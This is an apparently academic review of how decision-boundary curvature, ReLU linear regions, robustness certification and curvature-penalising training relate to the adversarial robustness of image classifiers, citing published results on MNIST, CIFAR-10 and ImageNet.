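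ReLU and ELU networks can differ greatly over shorter steps. In the two-input example, replacing both ReLU units with ELU changes the slope and the second derivative of F along x₂ at (0.2, −0.1) from zero to 3·exp(−0.1), or about 2.71. The ELU network's gradient therefore has a component along x₂, the direction that the ReLU network's gradient misses. A step of 1 along x₂ changes the slope by only 0.29 in the ELU network, compared with 3 in the ReLU network.

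The networks also have different weights in practice, because Paiton and colleagues trained theirs with ELU from the start. Their results make it plausible that adversarial training flattens the boundaries of ReLU networks at a coarse scale, and the pictures of ResNet-18 also support this. A direct test would measure finite-scale boundary curvature in matching ReLU networks over a range of h. It would also have to count the flat pieces of the boundary near an image, which exact computation on linear regions can do.

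### Correlation and cause

Paiton and colleagues describe a positive correlation between boundary curvature and adversarial vulnerability. The correlation comes mainly from comparing ordinarily trained networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training also changes the margins, the length of the gradient and the features that the network uses, among other things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curvature.

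Some of the correlation may even run in the opposite direction, with greater distance to the boundary limiting its curvature. The boundary cannot curve around an image more tightly than a ball of radius ‖r‖, so its positive curvature at the nearest point is at most 1/‖r‖. This limit falls from 10 to 1 as the distance grows from 0.1 to 1. Any training method that increases the distance therefore lowers the limit, whether or not it acts on curvature.

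Scale has a similar effect. Enlarging a boundary eightfold around an image multiplies its distance from the image by eight and divides all its curvatures by eight, without changing its shape. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the median distance rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, so we would expect a large fall in curvature from enlargement alone. The product of curvature and distance, which appears in the theorem on semi-random noise, does not change under enlargement. Comparing that product between the two networks would show whether adversarial training flattens the boundary's shape or only moves it outward.

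## How large linear regions are, and what can be certified from them

For a ReLU network, the linear distance formula is exact if the nearest adversarial example lies close enough to the input. Measurements on trained networks show that this is rare. If it were common, kinks would hardly matter for robustness, and a few gradients would be enough to certify an image.

### The distance to the nearest kink

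Let uⱼ(x) be the input to ReLU unit j, which switches where uⱼ = 0. Inside a linear region uⱼ is affine in x, so the distance to the hyperplane where it reaches zero has the same form as the distance to a flat decision boundary. The smallest of these distances is

kink distance = min over j of |uⱼ(x)| / ‖∇uⱼ(x)‖.

For l-infinity perturbations, the denominator changes as it does in the linear distance formula. The hyperplanes of units in deeper layers depend on the activation pattern at x, so some are wrong farther from x, where other units have switched. The minimum distance is still correct, because the shortest path to the nearest hyperplane crosses no other.

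Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compare the kink distance with the linear distance, which is the smallest value of |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖ over all rival classes. If the linear distance is no larger than the kink distance, it is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. Otherwise, no boundary lies within the kink distance of x, so the kink distance is a lower bound on the true distance. The smaller of the two is therefore always a valid certificate. Singla and Feizi derive the same bound in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*.

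In the two-input example F(x₁, x₂) = max{0, x₁} + 3·max{0, x₂} − 1, the units' inputs at (0.2, −0.1) are 0.2 and −0.1, and both have gradients of length 1. The kink distance is 0.1 and the linear distance is 0.8, so the certificate is the smaller of the two, 0.1, although the true distance is about 0.35. At (0.9, −0.5), the kink distance is 0.5 and the linear distance is 0.1, so the certificate is 0.1, which equals the true distance.

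The comparison can miss cases in which the linear distance is correct. At (0.9, −0.09), the kink distance is 0.09 and the linear distance is 0.1, so the certificate is only 0.09. The true distance is 0.1, and the nearest boundary point, (1, −0.09), lies in the same region as the input.

Checking neighbouring regions improves the certificate. To cross the nearest kink, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein flip one entry of the activation pattern and recompute the affine map. In the example at (0.2, −0.1), the region beyond x₂ = 0 contains a point of the decision boundary 0.35 away, which gives an upper bound on the distance to that boundary. The lower bound rises to 0.2, the distance to the kink at x₁ = 0. The two regions with x₁ < 0 contain no closer point of the decision boundary, so searching all four regions shows that the distance is exactly 0.35. A real network has far too many regions to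 search them all, and Croce et al. stopped after five neighbours.

### Region sizes after ordinary training

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) measured kink distances for a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Over the 10,000 test images, the median l2 distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. No two test images shared a linear region.

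The decision boundary is much further away than the nearest kink. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein found adversarial perturbations with an average length of 0.98, on the order of a thousand times the median kink distance in the other network. Across three image collections and three architectures, they could prove that the linear distance was exact for between 0.00% and 1.12% of test images.

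*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explains why kinks are so close. In a network with random weights, each unit adds a roughly constant area of kinks to a given volume of input space, so the total area is proportional to the number of units N. The paper proves that the average distance to the nearest kink is at least a constant divided by N. In its experiments on MNIST, the average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, which is between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with 192 hidden units.

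Their theory also predicts that a line through input space crosses a number of regions proportional to N, rather than the exponential number possible in principle. In the experiments, the constant of proportionality was close to 1 before training and changed little afterwards. Networks with exponentially many regions exist but are fragile. One construction makes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removes most of the linear pieces.

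The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 applies ReLU to about 557,000 values. Hanin and Rolnick did not test whether the same scaling holds for this network. If it does, the nearest kink would be about a millionth of a unit away, compared with the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

A network can have small linear regions without strong finite-scale curvature. The random network with 10,000 hidden units discussed earlier has a kink very close to the input, but the gradient changes at its kinks largely cancel. Robustness depends on the combined effect of the kinks between the image and the decision boundary, which cannot be inferred from the distance to the nearest kink.

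### Long, narrow regions

A region can be thin in one direction and very long in another. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, examined MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. For each of 1,000 test images and each class, they searched the image's linear region for the point where the network gave that class the highest probability. This is a convex problem because the logits are affine within the region. In networks trained without batch normalisation or dropout (switching off random units during training), the furthest of these points was on average 24 to 26 from the image. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so no two images can be more than 56 apart.

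Some regions contained most of the classes. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the region around a test image contained 8.8 predicted classes on average, compared with 1.1 for a learning rate of 0.001. The two networks had almost the same test accuracy, 98.0% and 97.8%. At the lower learning rate, batch normalisation reduced the average to 2.6 classes and dropout to 1.0. But in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised it from 7.8 to 10.0.

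Zhang and Wu say this contradicts a conjecture by Hanin and Rolnick that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different labels. But the argument for the conjecture concerned inputs closer together than the typical kink distance, and the points Zhang and Wu found can be 25 apart. A region may contain a distant piece of the decision boundary even when the nearest piece is several kinks away in another direction.

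None of these networks was trained for robustness. Still, the comparison shows that ordinary training choices can greatly change the shape of linear regions with little effect on accuracy, so a difference in regions between two networks is weak evidence that they differ in robustness.

### Region density and robustness

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, relate robustness to the density of kinks around the data. They define local complexity as the area of kinks in a small ball around an input, divided by the ball's volume and averaged over the data. An input almost never lies exactly on a kink, so they add Gaussian noise to the biases, which moves the kinks, and average over the noise.

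The result is approximately a sum over the units that can affect the output, each contributing its gradient length ‖∇uⱼ(x)‖ times the probability density of its switching at x. Units with steep gradients and inputs near zero therefore contribute most, and they also have small kink distances.

Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation, a measure of how much the output changes over the data. They propose that this links local complexity to adversarial robustness, which would help explain 2024 experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data fell sharply late in training while robustness rose. Patel and Montúfar observed similar changes in their own experiments.

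The link depends on the slope of the network, so it is incomplete in the same way as other arguments based on slope alone. A network can have a low density of kinks and still have a small margin. Research on region density also covers networks trained without labels, for example in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026).

### Training that enlarges regions

Two groups trained networks to have larger linear regions, which allows a more direct test. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for each hidden unit:

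‖∇uⱼ(x)‖² + C · max{0, 1 − |uⱼ(x)|}.

It favours small gradients and unit inputs far from zero, which both increase the kink distance. Computing every unit's gradient by backpropagation would make a training step about 240 times slower. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the activation pattern, which makes the network affine, and compute derivatives by comparing its outputs at a few inputs. When they sample three pixels at random per step, training takes a little over twice as long as usual.

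On MNIST, the median kink distance rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%. Allowing accuracy to fall to 97% raised the distance to 0.0297, and some regions then contained images of different digits, such as a 1 and a 7. Lee and colleagues aimed for stable gradients because they make explanations of predictions more reliable. They did not claim that stable gradients ensure robustness, and a stable gradient can still be large.

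Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein penalise both a small kink distance and a small linear distance. The linear distance counts as negative for misclassified images, so the penalty also pushes these towards the correct side of the boundary. The share of test images with a provably exact l2 distance changed as follows for networks with 1,024 hidden units in total:

| Images | Hidden layers | Ordinary training | Training for large regions |
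|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1 | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| German traffic signs | 1 | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| German traffic signs | 10 | 0.14% | 94.86% |

For convolutional networks, the share never exceeded 0.09%, even with the penalty.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for short perturbations by numerical optimisation, on a traffic-sign network for which they had exact distances for nearly all 12,630 test images. For 18.5% of the test images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% longer.

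To find out what the larger regions contribute, they also trained networks with a penalty on the linear distance alone. The comparison below gives average certified distances, computed with the stronger method of Wong and Kolter described later, and average distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Network | Certified, both penalties | Certified, linear distance only | Attack, both penalties | Attack, linear distance only |
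|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Larger regions make robustness easier to prove but don't reliably increase it. Enlarging the regions raised the certified distance in every case, but the distance found by the attack rose in some cases and fell or stayed the same in others.

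### Counting the flat pieces of the boundary

Large regions away from the decision boundary give little information about its shape. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) therefore counts the flat pieces of the boundary itself. It writes the network as the difference between two convex functions, each the maximum of a finite set of affine functions, and represents each affine function a·x + b as the point (a, b) in a space with one extra dimension. On the upper surface of the convex hull of all these points, each edge that joins a point from one convex function to a point from the other corresponds to a piece of the boundary.

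In the two-input example, the convex functions are max{0, x₁, 3x₂, x₁ + 3x₂} and the constant 1. Three edges join the point for the constant to points from the other function, and each edge corresponds to one piece of the boundary. These pieces lie on the lines x₁ = 1, 3x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 1. The network has four linear regions, one of which contains no boundary.

Piwek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to separate two interlocking spirals in the plane. The averages over ten runs were:

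| Training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Accuracy | Accuracy with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% | – |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| With random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% | 98.9% |

Ordinary training quadrupled the number of boundary pieces while the number of regions fell, so the total number of regions is a poor guide to the complexity of the boundary. Robust training had a smaller effect on an easier problem with nine clusters of points, where ordinary training produced 43 pieces on average, training with noise 41 and adversarial training 36.

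These results fit the idea that robust training simplifies the boundary, but Piwek and colleagues measured robustness with random noise, so the results do not directly test adversarial robustness. The ordinary networks also fitted the spirals less well, which may account for some of their extra pieces. A count of pieces ignores their lengths and the angles between them, so it does not measure curvature. For example, a regular 100-sided polygon has more pieces than a square but much gentler corners.

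The finding is compatible with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that robust boundaries may need many pieces, because an ordinary network may use far more pieces than the minimum.

### Exact search over activation patterns

Piecewise linearity also allows exact verification when the nearest adversarial example lies in another region. To certify an image, a verifier must show that every margin function stays positive for every perturbation within the attacker's budget. With a fixed activation pattern and an l-infinity budget, the margins and constraints are linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program. There are finitely many patterns, so searching through all of them eventually gives an answer.

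Mixed-integer solvers search without listing every pattern. Suppose a unit's input u must lie between L < 0 and U > 0 within the budget. Its output h = max{0, u} satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ Ua, h ≤ u − L(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces h = u, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no such variable. Satisfiability solvers approach the same problem as a logical question, asking whether an input exists that lies within the budget and has a negative margin, and split into cases according to whether a unit is on or off.

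With k undecided units there may be 2ᵏ patterns to consider. Singla and Feizi cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. An experiment by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein shows that the number of undecided units matters greatly in practice. They gave a mixed-integer solver up to 120 seconds for each of 1,000 MNIST images, with an l-infinity budget of 0.1. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes, reaching the time limit on nearly every image, and certified at most 1% of them. For networks trained to have large regions, it finished in 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

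Adversarial training does not have the same effect on verification. The next table combines the solver's results with those of Wong and Kolter's method:

| Convolutional network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, budget 0.1: ordinary | 99.1% | 26.0% | 0% |
| MNIST: adversarial | 99.2% | 97.0% | 0% |
| MNIST: adversarial with large regions | 98.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
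| CIFAR-10, budget 2/255: ordinary | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10: adversarial | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10: adversarial with large regions | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained MNIST network may be nearly as robust as it appears under attack, but these verifiers could not prove this for any image. Adding the penalty on small regions closed the gap between the robustness measured by attacks and the robustness the verifiers could prove. It reduced clean accuracy slightly on MNIST and more on CIFAR-10. The solver was of little use for l2 budgets because it timed out in almost every case.

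### Bounds and branching

Bound propagation is faster because it computes a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum. It works layer by layer, computing a range for each unit's input from the ranges in the previous layer. If the final lower bound is positive, the image is certified. Otherwise, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

The function g(x) = max{0, x} − 2·max{0, x − 1} shows how a bound becomes loose. Suppose the margin is 1.5 − g(x) and the input x = 1 can be perturbed by up to 1, so x ranges from 0 to 2. The first unit's output is at most 2 and the second's is at least 0, so g(x) ≤ 2 and the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is inconclusive because it combines two extremes that cannot occur at the same x. The maximum of g is 1, so the margin is at least 0.5.

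Branching solves this by splitting on the state of the second unit. If it is off, x is at most 1 and g(x) = x ≤ 1. If it is on, x is at least 1 and g(x) = 2 − x ≤ 1. Both cases give a margin of at least 0.5, which certifies the input. In a large network, the verifier keeps splitting only the branches where the bound is still inconclusive, and stops if it finds an adversarial example. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, so the search gives a definite answer if it solves the linear problems exactly and has enough time.

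Better bounds reduce the need for branching. A verifier can get them by bounding each ReLU with linear functions of its input, rather than passing on only a range. For any α between 0 and 1, max{0, u} is at least αu. Applying this to the second unit of g with α = ½ gives g(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, which is exact and requires no split. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is 2. Wong and Kolter's method also uses linear constraints, and bounds an undecided unit from above by the straight line between its values at L and U.

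Certifying from a single linear region is much faster than these methods but gives a weaker certificate. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 units, Singla and Feizi report that it takes 0.04 seconds per image, compared with 13 to 21 seconds for three bound-propagation methods. They took the slower times from other papers, so some of the difference may come from hardware or software. On an MNIST network trained for large regions, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein obtained an average certified distance of 0.22 from one region and 0.29 after checking neighbouring regions, while Wong and Kolter's method gave 0.69.

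Verifiers that combine linear bounds with branching have since become the strongest general tools. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024 and can handle some convolutional networks with millions of parameters. Difficulty depends on the perturbation budget as well as the parameter count. A large network with a tiny budget can be easier to verify than a much smaller one with a realistic budget, which may leave too many units undecided for the search to finish.

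### From small networks to large ones

Most of the exact results above come from networks with about a thousand hidden units or from problems with two inputs. Piwek and colleagues state that their counting method is impractical for large models, especially as the input dimension and depth increase. The single-region certificate also becomes less useful as units are added, because the nearest kink gets closer even if the decision boundary does not move. The certificate succeeded on fully connected traffic-sign networks but not on convolutional networks trained on the same images.

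Training a network to have large linear regions makes it easier to verify but also changes the function it computes, so we cannot infer the distances, or the accuracy of attacks, on ordinary networks from exact distances on these ones. Certifying an ordinary network on a few images with limited compute has a similar limitation, because the images on which the search finishes may be unusually far from the decision boundary.

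Lee and colleagues found that computing even the distance to the nearest kink required too much computation for an 18-layer ResNet with about 270,000 input values, so they compared the gradient at each photograph with gradients at nearby inputs. Their penalty lowered the median, across photographs, of the largest gradient change they found by about 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, and left accuracy almost unchanged. On the small MNIST network, the same kind of penalty had increased the median kink distance fifteenfold.

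## Training methods that reduce curvature

Robust networks tend to have flatter decision boundaries and losses, but comparing trained networks cannot show that the flatness made them robust. A more direct test is to penalise curvature during training and measure the resulting robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) did this after observing that adversarial training flattens the loss.

### The gap between weak and strong attacks

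They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool, and attacked both versions on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The accuracies were:

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

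The difference between FGSM and PGD depends on how linear the loss is. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, and let γ be the largest error that the linear approximation makes within the budget ε:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g|, over all δ with no entry larger than ε.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) use γ to measure local linearity. No perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and FGSM raises it to at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ. A many-step attack can therefore raise the loss by at most 2γ more than FGSM does.

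A large gap between the success rates of PGD and FGSM proves that the loss is far from linear. Before fine-tuning, PGD succeeded where FGSM failed on at least 37.8% of the images. After fine-tuning, the gap was 4.1 points. A small gap does not prove that the loss is close to linear, because very large logits, for example, can make both attacks fail.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used finite differences to compute the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 test images. A few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made them much smaller.

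### The CURE penalty

Their penalty, CURE (curvature regularisation), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. For a random vector z with independent standard normal entries, this sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖². Estimating the average would take many gradient computations per image, and most random directions would miss the few large eigenvalues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore use one direction, the FGSM direction scaled to length one:

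z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

They replace Hz with a finite difference and absorb the factor 1/h² into the weight of the penalty, which becomes

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Training minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a multiple of this penalty. Unlike adversarial training, it never minimises the loss on a perturbed image.

"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks already trained normally, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then holding it there. The penalty had a weight of 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for WideResNet-28×10, a wider network with 28 layers.

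The size of the step relative to the attack budget is not entirely clear, because it depends on the pixel range. Since z has length one, h = 1.5 changes each of the 3,072 values by 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is 6.9/255, close to the budget. But the paper gives the range as 0 to 255, which would make the step about 300 times smaller than the budget. The larger step, from the 0 to 1 range, fits the paper's stated aim of measuring changes across a neighbourhood.

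With a budget of 8/255 and 20-step PGD, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CURE raised ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 12/255 from 0.9% to 28.4%. Adversarial training reached 33% in the same test.

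Robust accuracy rose throughout the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning while curvature fell. The sum of squared eigenvalues, estimated from 100 random directions, also fell, although the penalty used only one direction per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a cause of the robustness of adversarially trained networks rather than a by-product. They suggest that CURE falls short of adversarial training because of higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings. CURE takes less computation, with two backward passes per update compared with around ten for a strong training attack.

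### Is the robustness real?

A curvature penalty could in principle produce gradient masking. The softmax part of the loss Hessian shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so it can flatten its loss by scaling up its logits, without moving its decision boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the network's outputs at nearby inputs, and the network's accuracy under it was 44.5%. If the true gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

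AutoAttack later lowered these figures modestly, with Croce and Hein measuring robust accuracies of 33.7% for the CURE ResNet-18 and 38.5% for the WideResNet, falls of 2.6 and 2.9 points. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell by 3.0 points in the same evaluation. The AutoAttack component responsible for the falls maximises a ratio of logit differences. Multiplying all logits by a constant does not change this ratio, so scaling up the logits does not weaken the attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the CURE networks with accuracies of 43.5% and 47.7%. On a defence that did mask its gradients, Square Attack left 20.4%, while a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left 40.0%.

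Most of CURE's robustness is therefore real, as far as attacks can show, but it is modest by current standards. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 review reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. Much of the progress since CURE is unrelated to curvature. Pan and Yao (2026) note in *FastAT Benchmark* that leading models use larger architectures and up to hundreds of millions of generated training images. In their comparison, which allows only ResNet-18 and the original CIFAR-10 images, PGD training with averaged weights reaches 50.49%.

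### The gradient and the most curved direction

CURE measures curvature along the gradient, a choice with some empirical support. The average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

For a ReLU network, softmax alone could align the gradient of the loss with the direction in which the loss curves most. This is an inference from the formula for the loss Hessian, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not test it. With two classes, both directions lie along ∇F, where F is the difference between the two logits, so the cosine between them is exactly 1.

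With ten classes, the gradient and every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lie in the same subspace of at most nine dimensions. Two random directions in nine dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.27, so 0.02 is too low a baseline. The cosine should be much higher than 0.27 when the prediction is correct. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long. If the first class is correct, the cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector is 0.99. If the third is correct, it is only 0.28, because changing the label changes the gradient but not the Hessian.

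Softmax would therefore be enough to explain the cosine of 0.90 after fine-tuning. The ordinary network's 0.43 is harder to explain, since that network classified 94.9% of images correctly and should have had a cosine close to 1 for most of them. The most likely cause is that, over a finite step, the logit gradients jump at kinks and turn the most curved direction away from the gradient. If so, the rise to 0.90 is evidence that fine-tuning flattened the logits relative to the curvature that softmax adds. Computing the softmax term exactly and comparing its leading eigenvector with the measured one would test this.

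### What else the penalty changes

The softmax term also complicates the causal claim, because CURE is not zero for a network whose logits have no curvature. Suppose F is affine, and let p and p′ be the probabilities of the correct class before and after the step. The two loss gradients are −(1 − p)∇F and −(1 − p′)∇F, so the penalty is

(p − p′)² ‖∇F‖².

The penalty is the squared drop in the correct class's probability, multiplied by the squared slope of the margin. For an image with p = 0.9, a slope of 10 and a step of 0.1 directly towards the boundary, the probability falls to 0.77 and the penalty is 1.74. With a slope of 5 and the same initial probability, the penalty is 0.075, about 23 times smaller. Halving the slope also doubles the distance to the boundary, from 0.22 to 0.44, although neither network has any logit curvature.

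CURE directly rewards a gentler slope, which is enough to improve robustness if the margin stays the same. The gentler slope may cause both the fall in curvature during fine-tuning and the rise in robust accuracy.

Penalties on the exact input Hessian have this problem in a stronger form. In a ReLU network, the eigenvalue penalty of Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues measures only the softmax term, so it acts on slope and confidence but not on kinks. A method needs a finite step or a smooth activation to penalize the bending of the logits.

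### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues penalise slope and nonlinearity as separate terms. From the definition of γ, every perturbation δ within the budget satisfies

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |δ·g| + γ.

Qin and colleagues' method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), minimises ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·g|, where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst and λ and μ are weights. The inequality needs a gradient only at x, so it holds for a ReLU network at any input that is not on a kink, but they trained with softplus, a smooth activation, because they wanted a smooth loss.

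Finding δ* requires an inner search, as adversarial training does, but fewer steps can be enough. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, LLR used two steps where adversarial training used 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. LLR's accuracy under attack was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 69.2%. With a budget of 16/255, LLR had no such advantage, with 6.1% accuracy under attack compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

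On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they retrained several methods on the same wide residual network with softplus. TRADES, one of these methods, penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed version. The multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn:

| Method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
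| CURE | 84.5% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

CURE does better in Qin and colleagues' comparison than in its original experiments, an improvement they attribute largely to the learning-rate schedule, but it still comes last. The LLR model kept 52.84% accuracy under Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, compared with the published 52.81%. It was the only one of the 49 deterministic models they tested whose published robustness AutoAttack did not lower.

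Qin and colleagues suggest that LLR's accuracy falls little under the stronger attack because its loss is nearly linear. The table only partly supports this explanation. Accuracy falls by 2.1 points between the two attacks for LLR and 5.5 for adversarial training, but by only 1.1 for TRADES, which doesn't explicitly penalize nonlinearity.

They also removed the slope term and penalised γ alone. On a slightly smaller CIFAR-10 network, this reduced accuracy under the multi-targeted attack from 51.1% to 49.4%. On ImageNet it reduced accuracy under the untargeted attack from 47.0% to 41.3%. Most of the robustness therefore remained without the explicit slope term. But their appendix shows that, for the cross-entropy loss, a small γ itself forces the slope to be small:

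|δ·g| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p),

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that keeps only the softmax term of the Hessian. If e is negligible, p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, no perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than 0.47 to first order. So the experiment without the slope term does not isolate nonlinearity either.

### The sudden failure of one-step adversarial training

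Adversarial training with too few attack steps can produce a network that is neither locally linear nor robust. Qin and colleagues trained a wide residual network on adversarial examples from PGD with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, the networks classified about 84% of clean images correctly but had 0.0% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. Accuracy under that attack was 45.9% with four steps and 46.1% with sixteen. The linear approximation error γ was of order 10 with one or two steps and of order 0.1 with four or more.

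This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can happen within a single epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Before that, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%.

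FGSM training lowers the loss only at the end of one long step, so a network can satisfy it with a loss that rises and then falls along that step. The one-dimensional function g from the background section is an example. With a margin of −g, the loss is 0.74 at x = 0.1, peaks at 1.31 at x = 1, and falls to 0.69 at x = 2. From x = 0.1, FGSM with a budget of 1.9 jumps straight to x = 2 and misses the peak. As shown earlier, only a kink can cause such a fall in a ReLU network.

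In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed this shape in a collapsed network by varying the FGSM step length. Accuracy was low for a step of 2/255 but high again for 6/255. The network had overfitted to the length of the training perturbation as well as its direction.

Starting from a random point before the FGSM step, as Wong and colleagues proposed in 2020, postpones the failure. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest usable perturbation size from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. They argue that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Cutting the step of plain FGSM from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy with early stopping, compared with 36.4% for the full step. This was almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. The diversity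 of perturbations did not seem to matter, since PGD training was as effective when they moved every perturbation to a corner of the allowed cube, where FGSM perturbations also lie.

### Aligning gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between ∇ℓ(x) and ∇ℓ(x + η), where η is a random perturbation within the budget. Gradient alignment falls sharply when the network undergoes catastrophic overfitting. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the FGSM training loss that penalizes low alignment.

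GradAlign's penalty isolates the effect of kinks better than CURE does. In the two-class affine case, the loss gradients at all points are parallel, so the cosine between them is 1 regardless of slope or confidence. But GradAlign supplements adversarial training. It keeps the FGSM attack accurate, and training on the attacked images then provides the robustness. Its success therefore shows that linearity makes a single-step attack reliable, but not that linearity makes a network robust.

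Pan and Yao's benchmark gives these AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with the checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy:

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 2,943 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

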